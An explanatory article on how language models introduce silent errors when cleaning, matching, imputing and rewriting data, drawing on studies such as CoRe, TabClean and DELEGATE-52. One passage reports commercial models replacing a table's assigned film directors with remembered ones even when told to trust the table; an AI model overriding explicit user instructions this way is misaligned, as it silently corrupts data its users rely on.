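# Silent errors when language models clean, match and merge data at scale

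## How records are cleaned, matched and merged, and where language models come in

Data cleaning means correcting wrong, missing or inconsistent values in a data set. Entity resolution, which statisticians call record linkage, means finding which records describe the same real-world entity, such as a person, company or product. Organisations do both before they analyse data from more than one source. For example, a hospital joins its admissions to a death register, a bank compares its customers with sanctions lists, and a company combines its branches' supplier lists. For decades, organisations relied on hand-written rules, statistical scores and small models each trained for one data set. In the 2020s they also began to use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language.

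A language model can often tell that two spellings refer to the same firm, or that a date has its day and month reversed, without training examples from the files it is working on. It also makes mistakes, which tend to look like correct results. A wrong town in an address column, for example, still looks like a normal entry. A silent error is a wrong change, match or merge that triggers no warning and leaves the data looking valid. When a system makes millions of decisions, people read only a small part of them, so silent errors can pass into the analysis.

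### Three supplier records

Take an invented company whose northern and southern offices each keep a list of suppliers. The head office wants a single list.

| Record | File | Supplier | Town | Tax number | Paid this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | North | Tarnbrook Valves Ltd | Newcastle-under-Lyme | 4471 | £40,000 |
| N2 | North | Tarnbrook Valve Services Ltd | Newcastle upon Tyne | 9120 | £25,000 |
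| S1 | South | Tarnbrook Valvs | Newcastle | (not kept) | £30,000 |

N1 and N2 are different companies. S1 describes the same company as N1, but the information in S1 isn't enough to establish that. A clerk in the southern office would know it from the invoices.

The pipeline starts with repair, which replaces values that a person or a program judges to be wrong. A language model given S1 correctly changes "Valvs" to "Valves" but wrongly changes "Newcastle" to "Newcastle upon Tyne", a larger and better-known place.

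The next step is blocking, which uses little computation to select which pairs of records the system will compare. Three records make only three pairs, but two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion, far too many to examine closely. Suppose the blocking rule lets through only pairs with the same town. N2 and S1 now share a town, so they become a candidate pair, a pair that goes forward for a match decision. N1 and S1 can no longer be compared. A model later in the process cannot recover a match that an early filter has dropped, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of data preparation with language models.

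A matcher, which may be a formula or a language model, returns a decision or a score for each candidate pair. If it returns a score, the operator sets a threshold above which the system accepts the pair as a match. N2 and S1 have similar names, the same town and no conflicting tax numbers, so the system accepts them. This is a false match, in which two records of different entities are declared the same. The wrong repair that produced it also produced a missed match between N1 and S1, two records of the same entity that the system left apart.

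Clustering uses the accepted pairs to group records into clusters, each of which the system treats as one entity. Here, N2 and S1 form one cluster, and N1 is in another by itself. Merging then writes one record for each cluster. For N2 and S1, it keeps the fuller name and the tax number from N2 and adds up the payments, and S1 no longer has its own row.

A buyer wants to ask the larger supplier for a discount. The finished list shows £55,000 for Tarnbrook Valve Services and £40,000 for Tarnbrook Valves, but the true figures are £25,000 and £70,000, so the buyer calls the wrong company. An accountant would probably start by checking the number of suppliers and the £95,000 total, and both are correct.

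### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the system finds. In the run above, the system declared one match, which was false, and missed the only true one, so both measures are zero. For repairs, precision is the share of changes that are correct, and recall is the share of real errors that the system corrects. The model changed two faulty values and got one right, so both measures are one half.

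A different blocking rule gives a more instructive result. Suppose the system compares all pairs whose names start with the same word. All three pairs go forward, and the matcher accepts N1 with S1 and N2 with S1, but rejects N1 with N2 because their tax numbers differ. One of the two declared matches is correct, so precision is 1/2. The system has found the only true match, so recall is 1. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

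F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If the clustering step then groups all records linked by a chain of accepted matches, N1 and N2 end up in the same cluster through S1, even though the matcher rejected that pair. Precision falls to 1/3 and F1 to 0.5 when counted over the pairs in the cluster. Scoring only the match decisions would not show this drop.

The false match rate is the share of truly different pairs that a system declares to be matches. Because nearly all pairs in large files are different, even a rate that sounds negligible can produce many false matches. Two files of 100,000 records each, with 50,000 entities in common, contain almost ten billion pairs of records that refer to different entities. At a false match rate of one in a million, a system that finds every true match also declares about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is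 only about 83 percent.

### Weights for and against a match

The standard statistical account of the match decision is Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), which treats the decision as a problem of weighing evidence. For each field, the method estimates the probability of the observed comparison result among pairs that truly match (*m*) and among pairs that do not (*u*). The field's weight is the logarithm of *m*/*u*. Agreement on a name adds a positive weight, which is larger for rare names; disagreement adds a negative weight, and a missing name adds zero. The weights can be summed across fields if the comparison results are independent of one another among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. Pairs with totals above an upper threshold become links, those below a lower threshold become non-links, and people review the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved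 that, for chosen limits on the rates of false links and false non-links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided and so minimizes the need for "expensive manual linkage operations".

The supplier records show how a repair can distort this calculation. Suppose towns agree in 80 percent of matching pairs and in 2 percent of different pairs. With logarithms to base 2, agreement on the town then adds about 5.3 points to a pair's score and disagreement subtracts about 2.3. If the town in S1 is left as "Newcastle", it differs from both full names and lowers both pairs' scores equally. A blank would change neither score. Once the model changes the town to "Newcastle upon Tyne", the field favours the wrong pair by 7.6 points because of a guess. This can move a doubtful pair that would have gone to a reviewer into the range where the system links records automatically.

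### What the language model does

A language model can be used at almost any point in this pipeline, and where it is used affects how its errors spread. In the simplest arrangement, the operator puts rows of the table into a prompt and the model returns corrected values. Cocoon-Cleaner, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues describe, works through sampled values of each column, for example 1,000 at a time, and fixes misspellings and inconsistent formats. IterClean runs a loop in which the same model detects errors, checks its own findings and makes the repairs. Such loops can remove mistakes, but the survey warns that they can also introduce new ones or compound hallucinations, which are content that a model has made up. Direct editing can also miss duplicates, because a prompt with one row or a small batch cannot show that a supposedly unique number occurs again elsewhere in the table.

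The model can also write a program that edits the values, instead of editing them itself. It looks at a sample and produces code or rules, which the computer applies to every row. This costs far less for large tables, and a person can read the code or rules. LLMClean, for instance, has a model derive rules such as "the postal code determines the city" and uses them to find and repair inconsistent values. But if the sample contains errors, the model may write a rule that treats them as correct, and the program will then apply that rule to the whole file. Evaporate, a system that extracts tables from documents, guards against faulty code by generating several candidate functions and combining their results.

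The most direct way to match records with a language model is to show it two records and ask whether they describe the same entity. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) prints one such prompt, written for records of sanctioned people and companies. It tells the model to look for conflicts instead of similarities, to treat missing fields as normal, and to answer "positive" unless it finds an explicit contradiction. The model returns its one-word answer with a brief explanation. Defaulting to "positive" suits sanctions data, where the same person appears under many spellings. Given N2 and the repaired S1, a model following this prompt would have little reason to answer anything but "positive", since S1 has no tax number that could conflict.

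A model that judges one pair at a time also doesn't see the other possible matches. Some systems therefore have the model choose among candidates. ChatEL retrieves several possible entities and poses a multiple-choice question, while COMEM uses a medium-sized model to rank the candidates and a stronger one to decide among the best. A model that saw S1 beside both N1 and N2 would at least have a chance to notice the ambiguity. LLM-CER goes further and has the model sort a whole batch of records into groups in one pass, which avoids many separate comparisons. This combines matching and clustering in one step and leaves no pairwise scores to inspect.

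The most autonomous arrangement is the agent, a model that plans its own steps, calls other programs and uses their results to decide what to do next. CleanAgent turns a request into calls to ready-made functions, such as one that puts a date column into a given format. AutoDCWorkflow assembles a series of operations for OpenRefine, a widely used data-cleaning program. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues find that agents can clean more of a data set but that current systems "lack effective safeguards against error accumulation and hallucinated cleaning". They describe general methods for making agents more reliable, such as uncertainty estimates and self-correction, as mostly heuristic and unfit for direct use in cleaning tasks that demand strict guarantees of correctness. They also note that developers have fully built and studied relatively few agent systems for data preparation, so their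 warning rests more on how existing designs work than on a count of errors in use.

To cut costs, many organisations use the language model only to produce training examples. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the retailer Walmart, describes one such system. A large model labels candidate pairs according to written matching rules, and a much smaller matcher learns from these labels and then processes the full data. The large model costs about $450 per million pairs and the small matcher $12. The engineers tested the system on public benchmarks of up to five million records. The large model labels only a small part of the data, but the small matcher can learn its mistakes and repeat them across the rest.

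### Two systems in use

Shopify, a platform for online shops, uses language models to process listings from millions of merchants, who describe their goods however they like. It handles more than 10 million product updates a day. Models assign each product to a category, extract its brand, colour and size, and shorten its title to a standard form. Further steps propose which listings show the same product, remove doubtful links and merge the listings that are still linked into one record. That record serves as "the authoritative source for downstream systems" such as search and shopping assistants. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Shopify's Global Catalogue*, presented by Guindon, Ohayon and colleagues at a machine-learning conference in 2025, reports a load of about 40 million model calls, or 16 billion tokens (short pieces of text a model processes). Shopify's summary of the talk gives these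 as daily figures. At that daily volume, if one call in a thousand returned a wrong value, the system would add 40,000 wrong values a day.

Shopify found commercial models too expensive at this volume, and in 2025 it used an open model that it had trained further on its own data. The model had seven billion parameters, which was small for the time. The Walmart figures show a similar pattern. In a large pipeline, a small, cheap model often makes most of the decisions, so the error rate that matters is that model's rather than that of the strongest models.

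A later account by Shopify describes how it groups listings within a single shop. Fixed rules handle most shops, and only a small percentage need a language model. For these, one pass of the model proposes groups from sets of up to 200 similar products, and another pass looks for items that do not belong. Shopify sets a hard minimum for precision and then maximises recall, because if the system merges the men's and women's versions of a sneaker, a customer receives the wrong shoes, whereas customers can usually still find a jacket colour that the system fails to group.

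OpenSanctions combines 293 public sources from 45 jurisdictions into one database of sanctioned and politically exposed people and companies. A missed match may let a sanctioned person through, so its rule-based matcher accepts many false candidates, which analysts then sort out, according to Smith and colleagues. Their study tested language models, but the service did not use them. One decision to merge records can also trigger others. When two records of a person merge, the matching records of the posts that person held merge automatically, so about a third of the labels in the published collection of 755,540 pairs did not come from a separate judgement by an analyst.

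### Why nobody notices

Many language model failures are easy to notice. In Shopify's early trials, the model skipped products, merged their identification numbers, invented brands or returned text that the next program could not read. Shopify solved much of this with a strict template that requires a brand and a model name for every product in the batch, so the model can no longer leave a product out. But the template checks only that each brand is a piece of text, so it accepts invented brands as well as real ones. Format checks like this are useful, but they remove only the errors that would have stopped the program, and the remaining errors are correctly formatted.

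Checking the content is harder, because outside a benchmark there is usually no list of correct answers. The southern office, for example, did not know the town's full name, which is why a model was needed to supply it. An operator can still test whether the data obey the rules, and Zhou and colleagues formally define repair in these terms, requiring that the error detector find nothing more to flag afterwards. "Newcastle upon Tyne" meets this condition and "Newcastle" may not, so the wrong repair improves the measured quality of the table. High match scores also offer little protection against errors. Smith and colleagues describe two men on a Pakistani list of proscribed persons who share a name but have different fathers and different national identity numbers. The rule-based matcher scored the pair at 0.98, close to the maximum.

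The evidence needed to detect an error may also be lost. If a program overwrites the old value and keeps no log, a later reader cannot see that S1 originally contained only "Newcastle", or that the town was a guess. Merging removes more evidence because it reduces several records to one and drops the disagreements between them.

That later reader often took no part in preparing the data. The buyer in the example receives a list of suppliers without scores or rejected candidates, and has no reason to ask about a town. Pavani and colleagues describe the consequence of a wrong match in production as "a permanently merged cluster that downstream consumers inherit". The engineer who runs the pipeline could look up how the cluster arose but does not know that Tarnbrook Valves is the larger supplier, and the southern clerk, who knows the company, never sees the merged list.

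## How a model repairs values in a table

When a model edits a table directly, it receives a batch of rows with instructions to correct the errors and leave correct cells alone. It returns a list of edits, each with a row, a column and a new value, and a program writes the new values into the table. For the supplier record S1, the list would contain the sound correction to the name and the wrong guess at the town. The program can check that the row and column exist, but it cannot distinguish the sound edit from the guess because both have the same form and neither records where the new value came from.

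### Where the right value comes from

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, sort errors by the evidence that remains for repairing them. Sometimes the damaged cell itself contains enough information. For example, in a table of craft beers, a city cell contains "San Francisco CA" and the state cell beside it is empty. Anyone who knows the desired format can split the text without knowing anything about San Francisco.

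Other errors leave a few candidate values visible in the data. In a table of films, some year cells contain a range such as "2014 2015 2016", and the correct year is usually the middle one. Similarly, if the batch contains N1 and N2 as well as S1, their towns are the two candidates for the town in S1, but seeing both is not enough to determine which is correct.

For the remaining errors, the table does not contain the answer. In the row for the film *American Ultra*, the cell for its identifier in the film database IMDb contains "american_ultra", the film's name in web addresses on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The correct identifier, tt3316948, can't be worked out from the rest of the row, so the model has to remember it, look it up or leave the cell alone. Some systems look values up. RetClean, which Zhou and colleagues cover, searches a large store of other data for evidence before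 it fills a cell.

How hard an error is to repair also depends on what data the model is given. A model can't restore a damaged phone number from its row alone, but another row for the same hospital may contain the number intact. Even a repair that looks mechanical can fail to match the answer key, the corrected table that researchers score against. The film table has 105 running times in hours and minutes. Converting them to minutes gives the answer key's value in only 50 cases, and in the other 55 the answer key has a different running time.

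### Tables with invented names

The tables that researchers use to test cleaning systems describe real hospitals and films, so a correct repair may come from the table or from what the model learned in training. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues gave models the same errors under different names in their study, CoRe. They started from three public benchmarks, on hospitals, films and beers, and built three versions of each: one with other real records, one with invented names made of English words, and one with names made of meaningless syllables. In the invented versions they also replaced identifying details such as addresses and registration numbers, but kept all other values and the position of every error. They built the hospital and film versions three times with different random choices and the beer versions once, which makes 21 tables.

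Eight models repaired these tables in batches of 20 rows. Four were commercial (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol), and four were smaller open models (Qwen2.5 in three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B). Each row in a batch described a different entity, so a model could not copy a value from another record of the same hospital. The table shows how many errors DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired correctly.

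| Error | Cells with the error | Real names | English-word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film year given as a range | 190 | 173 | 35 | 25 |
| Film identifier from the wrong site | 190 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Film running time wrong or missing | 187 | 90 | 42 | 41 |
| Commas in the number of film ratings | 768 | 2 | 24 | 90 |
| Beer city and state in one cell | 127 | 20 | 8 | 22 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on film years fell from 91 percent with real names to 18 percent with word names and 13 percent with syllable names, although the year cells were identical in all three versions. A model that always chose the middle year would score 88 percent on any version, because that year is correct in 167 of the 190 cases. With invented films, DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly chose the first year and did worse than a random pick from the range, which would be right about three times in ten. The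 other commercial models' scores fell similarly, from 171–176 correct years to 24–48.

On the hospital table, nearly every error is an "x" in place of a letter or digit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 for repairing names, addresses and other identifying values fell from 0.88 with real hospitals to 0.50 with word names and 0.16 with syllable names. In the syllable version, it still located most of the damaged cells (detection F1 0.73). Finding damaged values but repairing them wrongly is likely to produce silent errors, because a wrong repair removes the stray "x" that showed the value was damaged.

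Whether names were real mattered much less when a repair only changed the format. On the beer table, seven of the eight models showed no significant drop when syllable names replaced real ones. The exception, Qwen3.8-Max, separated 122 of 127 cities from their states with real names but only 82 with syllable names. Repairs to the rating counts even improved with syllable names, for no obvious reason. All 90 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct repairs to the rating counts in the syllable version fell in seven of the 50 batches, so the finished column had commas in some stretches and none in others.

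### What renaming shows

Some of these results are weaker evidence than others that models rely on remembered facts. The number of correct film identifiers was bound to fall to zero, because an invented film has no IMDb number to remember. The fall shows that the 78 correct identifiers came from knowledge of the films, but it does not measure how well the model reads a table. The same is true of much of the drop on hospitals, because 97 of the 219 damaged identifying values in the syllable version were numbers, and nobody could work out a missing digit of a made-up phone number from the row.

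The year result avoids this problem, since the candidate years stayed in the cell. But the instructions never stated which year to choose, so a person given invented films would also have had to guess. The experiment shows that the high score on real films depended on recognising them. It does not show whether the model would choose the middle year if told to.

Besides making values unfamiliar, renaming produces odd-looking names and random postal codes that no longer fit the state in the same row. Yang and colleagues therefore gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 corrected example rows and the position of every error. With word names, the model's F1 on identifying values in the hospital table rose to 0.76, still well below the 0.98 it reached on fresh real records. For films, the corresponding scores were 0.09 and 0.67.

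Another possible explanation is that models had memorised the benchmark files. To test this, the researchers showed models ten consecutive rows and asked for the next one. On values that simple patterns in the file could not predict, the best accuracy was 32 out of 375. The models therefore seem to have general knowledge of hospitals and films, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only commercial model in this test. All four commercial models also did better on fresh real records of hospitals and films than on the benchmark, which is hard to explain if they had memorised the files. They did worse on beers, but the fresh beers came from far fewer breweries, so those two scores are hard to compare.

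Among the three sizes of Qwen2.5, the gap between real hospital names and hospital names invented from syllables grew from 0.20 to 0.52 as the model grew, because the larger models improved on real names but stayed near zero on invented ones. GPT-6.1-Sol showed that a model can repair unfamiliar names when the batch contains a usable pattern. The invented names drew on only 24 syllables, which was enough to determine the originals of 95 damaged names. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, and the other commercial models restored between 8 and 12.

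The invented tables are probably the better guide for a company cleaning its own supplier list. Most suppliers are not famous, so a score on well-known hospitals is likely to overstate how well a model will repair their records. But if the same supplier appears in several rows, the company may have an advantage that the 20-row batches were designed to remove.

### Facts that override the table

Models can also overwrite correct values with facts they remember. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues took the 2008 thriller *Taken*, directed by Pierre Morel, and entered Stanley Kubrick as its director in both the table and the answer key, so the correct response was to leave the cell alone. They did the same with other well-known films and counted only those whose real director the model could name when asked. In a control version, they replaced the film's title with an invented one, "Drikel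 Jouiou", and kept all other cells the same. The results table shows how often models replaced the assigned director with the real one.

| Model | Standard instructions | Instructions to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |
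| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

Under the standard instructions, the commercial models restored the real director for 68 to 100 percent of the films. No model did so when the title was invented, so the familiar title prompted these edits. When the researchers told the models to prefer evidence in the table to real-world knowledge, the commercial models restored the real director for 0 to 40 percent of the films.

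The edits made under the standard instructions are not clearly errors, since someone who asks for a clean film table probably does want Pierre Morel. The edits in the second column are more worrying because the models made them against an explicit instruction. A reviewer would also find these edits hard to catch, because anyone who looks up *Taken* will find Pierre Morel and approve the change. Such edits do harm when a table differs from public knowledge for a good reason, for example because it holds test data or a newer address than the one in the model's training text.

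Models replaced cities much less often than directors. Under the standard instructions, no model restored the real city for more than about 4 percent of the hospitals it knew, or 14 percent of the breweries. We therefore can't use the film figures to estimate how often models overwrite correct values in general. But when the researchers changed one letter of each film title, so that *Taken* became "Takun", DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored 91 percent of the titles. Users usually want this, but not if a company spells its name oddly on purpose.

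Yang and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini model. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, included a small Gemini model in a related experiment where models answered questions about football tables with altered facts. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy from the alterations when the answer was in a single cell. It lost 10 points when it had to follow links between tables, and 19 when it also had to order or compare rows. On these hardest questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from about 95 to 89 percent. Answering questions is a different task from cleaning, but the pattern suggests that remembered facts interfere more when a model needs more steps to use the evidence in the table.

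A value can look wrong just because it is unusual. If most suppliers receive about £30,000 a year, a payment of £3 million may be a typing error or the company's largest contract. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, planted both errors and unusual but valid values in credit, medical and radiation data. The small language model used, gpt-oss-20b, overwrote none of the valid values, but this is weak reassurance because it attempted few repairs. The experiment gives clearer evidence that spotting a suspicious value is easier than finding its replacement. The best set-up with a language model reached an F1 of 0.42 at finding errors, yet no set-up proposed the expected value in more than 2.8 percent of the repairs that Fadlallah could check.

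### Filling empty cells

An empty cell provides less information than a damaged one. Statisticians usually fill gaps by imputation, which estimates each missing value from the other columns and rows. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with established methods on 29 data sets and found the familiarity effect in Claude and Gemini too. Twenty of the data sets were public ones that Gemini had suggested, on the assumption that models would know them. The other nine contained artificial numbers.

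The study measured the typical error as a share of each column's range. In one setting, the chance that a value was missing depended on another column. On the public data in this setting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's error was between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on how many values were missing, while the error of MICE, a standard statistical method, was between 0.21 and 0.30. On the artificial data MICE did better, with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 0.26 for Claude. When the missing values were mostly high ones, the methods were about equal on artificial data. The two groups of data sets differ in structure as well as familiarity, so this comparison isolates the effect of familiarity less well than CoRe's paired tables do, but the result is in the same direction.

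Mangussi and colleagues also checked for hallucinations, mainly by counting unusable replies, such as those with the wrong number of columns. Claude and Gemini gave no unusable replies on the artificial data, but their values were mostly less accurate than those from MICE. Their errors were correctly formatted numbers, which this test cannot detect.

Survey answers are harder to fill in because the completed table has to keep the variety of real opinions. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) filled in more than five million answers from American and German surveys. They tried six open models, with and without examples from similar respondents. The best set-up used gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples for each missing answer. Its errors were about as large as those of MICE, but each run took about 15 minutes, compared with seconds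 for MICE, and its uncertainty ranges missed the true figure more often. It was least reliable on surveys about race and about gender and leadership.

Holtdirk and colleagues found that accuracy on individual answers was a poor guide to the quality of the completed data. A method that always fills in the likeliest answer is often right about individual respondents, but it makes them look more alike than they are, which distorts later estimates.

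### Programs instead of edits

*TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a cleaning program instead of editing cells. People first correct a small sample of rows, which typically takes one or two hours. TabClean's models then diagnose the errors in the sample and write a Python program to repair them. The system runs the program on the sample, compares the result with the human corrections and sends the mistakes back for another attempt. It keeps the best version so far, because later attempts are sometimes worse.

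Each rule in the program has guards, which are conditions a cell must meet before the rule may change it. The value must match a known error pattern, not already be in the desired format, and lie in the intended column or range. The sample must also contain enough evidence for the repair. If the right value depends on outside knowledge, the system should leave the cell alone.

On a benchmark of 200,000 tax records, TabClean finished in under five minutes and spent eight cents on model calls, while IterClean, the system from the previous section that checks and repairs values in a loop, cost $93.49. TabClean's program also makes the same change each time it runs, whereas repeated passes by a model can add new errors. The tax program made 118,150 repairs that the answer key counts as correct. That is far too many to inspect, but Wang and colleagues print the program's two main rules in a few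 lines.

One of those rules removes leading zeros from postal codes, so 00627 becomes 627, which is invalid because American postal codes have five digits. The program still scored a precision of 1.00 because the answer key also leaves out the zeros. A model editing cell by cell might have made this mistake in only some rows, but the program makes it in every row that matches and will do so again on next year's file. Someone who knows postal codes could spot the rule in a minute if they read the program's code.

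Programs can also overwrite values that are valid but rare. One of TabClean's standard repairs looks for a column that nearly determines another and replaces exceptions with the majority value. If nine of a supplier's ten records list Leeds and the tenth correctly lists a branch in York, this repair could change York to Leeds. The guards are meant to prevent this, but they can only use evidence in the table and the sample. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program built this way may be unable to tell a valid but rare value from an error.

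Yang and colleagues also ran TabClean on their renamed tables, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its model. On identifying values, it scored at least 0.96 for hospitals and 1.00 for beers, whatever the names, and almost zero for films. TabClean had access to the whole table, including other records of the same hospital, so these scores don't by themselves show that programs work better than direct edits. Baran, an older repair system that does not use a large language model, also scored above 0.9 on hospitals when given the whole table and the position of each error. The missing identifiers and credits did not appear anywhere in the film table, so a program could not copy them.

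### When the answer key is wrong

The postal codes show how a flawed answer key can cause a mistake to be scored as correct. The clearest case is Rayyan, a benchmark of 1,000 records of biomedical articles. Its "dirty" table and its answer key differ in 948 cells, 722 of which are dates. In all 722, the key's value looks like the result of a faulty spreadsheet conversion. For example, the dirty table has 1/1/13 and the key has 1/13/01, which in American notation changes 1 January 2013 to 13 January 2001. The key also gives the page range 70-6 as "Jun-70".

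Yang and colleagues compared a sample of these cells with PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and could match 44 dates to an article. The year in the dirty table agreed with the publication year in 42 cases, while the year in the answer key disagreed with it in 43. The benchmark does not document what the date column means, so the publication year is a reasonable but uncertain check.

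TabClean was given 150 corrected rows of this table to learn from, and those rows contained the conversion. On the remaining rows, 461 of its repairs matched the answer key, and 434 of those, or 94 percent, reproduced the faulty dates. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 on Rayyan, while Yang and colleagues, who scored the output published with the system, report 0.71. Neither score measures how many dates TabClean got right. Part of the gap between the scores arises because Wang and colleagues count a change as false only if the cell was correct before, so replacing one wrong value with another does not lower precision. This cannot explain the whole gap, because recall also differs, at 0.85 against 0.57.

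DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an F1 of 0.002 on the same benchmark when it edited the table directly. In one cell, a spreadsheet had apparently turned a journal's serial number into "Mar-22". The model replaced it with 0003-3022, the number in the matching PubMed record, but got no credit because the answer key has "22-Mar". The hospital benchmark's answer key also wrongly puts Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, Alabama, although its city, Sheffield, is in Colbert County. Three of the commercial models corrected the county in some of the hospital's rows, and the scoring counted each correction as an error.

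## Errors when a model rewrites whole files or runs the pipeline

A model that returns a list of edits can damage only the cells on that list. If a user asks for the whole corrected file instead, the model writes out every value again, including those nobody asked it to change. Suppose a list of 100,000 suppliers has four values per record, and the model miscopies one value in 100,000. Each rewrite then adds about four wrong values. When asked to correct "Valvs" in S1, the model might also change the £30,000 payment to £3,000 or drop another supplier's row.

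If the new file keeps the old layout, a program can compare the two and list every difference. This is harder when the user asked the model to reorganise the data, because the requested changes then affect most lines.

Rewriting a whole file can also undo other people's work. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the title of a shared paper while a co-author revises a section. The agent writes back the full text it read earlier with the new title, erasing the co-author's revision. The title is correct and no error appears. A clerk who corrects an address while a model rewrites the supplier list could lose the correction in the same way.

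### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses pairs of edits that cancel each other out to measure how damage builds up over many rewrites. In one example, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model merges these files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure errors without preparing a correct answer for each edit.

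The DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each run has ten round trips, or 20 edits. The documents to be edited are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and come with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related topic but not needed for the task. After each round trip, a program scores how closely the result matches the original, from 0 to 100. It ignores harmless changes, such as rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, but penalises changing the amount to 800 g.

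Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. After 20 edits, the three best were Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9), Claude 4.6 Opus (73.1) and GPT 5.4 (71.5). These three lost an average of about 25 points, compared with about 50 across all 19 models. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as a quarter of the content, but the score weights some parts of a document more than others, so it does not mean that a quarter of the entries were wrong.

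The damage was also uneven. For the three best models, more than 80 percent of the loss came from round trips that each lost at least 10 points. By the end, 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55 percent of GPT 5.4's had had at least one such drop. Many other round trips were nearly perfect, so a user who finds the first few results clean can't assume the next one will be.

Laban and colleagues also counted entries before and after, in the 38 fields where such a count made sense. Missing entries accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Most of the Claude models' loss came from entries that were present but wrong. Counting rows is therefore a better check on weak models than on strong ones. The count also stays the same if a model loses one row and duplicates or invents another.

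### File size, distractors and tools

The table shows GPT 5.4's scores under different conditions.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Size test, 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Size test, 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The size test was a separate experiment without distractors. It used documents from only five fields: a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, satellite data and a spreadsheet. All are made up of separate entries, and they are the closest in the benchmark to the tables that companies clean. The researchers cut each document down to several sizes and used the same instructions at every size. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Even the largest version would hold only about 300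 records the length of N1. Splitting a table into batches keeps files small, but the model can miss duplicates when the matching records are in different batches.

Distractor files made little difference at first, but removing them raised the final score by about 6 points. Old versions of a supplier list or a neighbouring department's files might act as distractors in a cleaning job, so it makes sense to give the model only the files it needs.

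In the available results for structured records, the category that includes ledgers, GPT 5.2 scored 91.5 after one round trip, compared with 97.3 on science and engineering files and 95.6 on code and configuration files. Across the whole benchmark, however, it did better on documents that were repetitive or had many numbers, features that most tables share. Splitting and merging files had worse results than local changes to text, although the correlation was weak.

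Laban and colleagues found that the final scores of four GPT models fell by an average of 6 points when the models were given a basic harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carries out its commands. The models could read, write or delete a whole file, run Python code, or finish, but they had no command for changing a single line. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45 percent of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10 percent. For most other edits, they wrote out files in full, so the experiment provides little evidence about tools that confine a change to a few cells.

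### How far the result applies to data cleaning

DELEGATE-52 leaves out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and many cleaning tasks are like this. For example, a model can write a program to put all dates into one format, as the previous section describes, so the other columns never pass through the model. The benchmark is more relevant to jobs that require reading, such as assigning payments to categories based on their descriptions. Even for these jobs, the model could return just a record number and a category for each payment, and a program could add the categories to the original table.

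Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check their answers during training. A supplier list has no comparable test, because a table with a wrong payment still opens normally.

Few real files go through ten round trips, and after one, the three best models scored between 94 and 97. GPT 5.4 also finished higher when it repeated one pair of edits ten times (87) than when the edits varied (67). A pipeline that runs the same step every night on fresh data would not accumulate errors this way, although each night's output could contain new ones. However, the scores may be too high, because models carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six edits, and a partial edit is easier to reverse.

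The models tested are also out of date. The newest came out in March 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from late 2026. Scores rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so newer models probably lose less.

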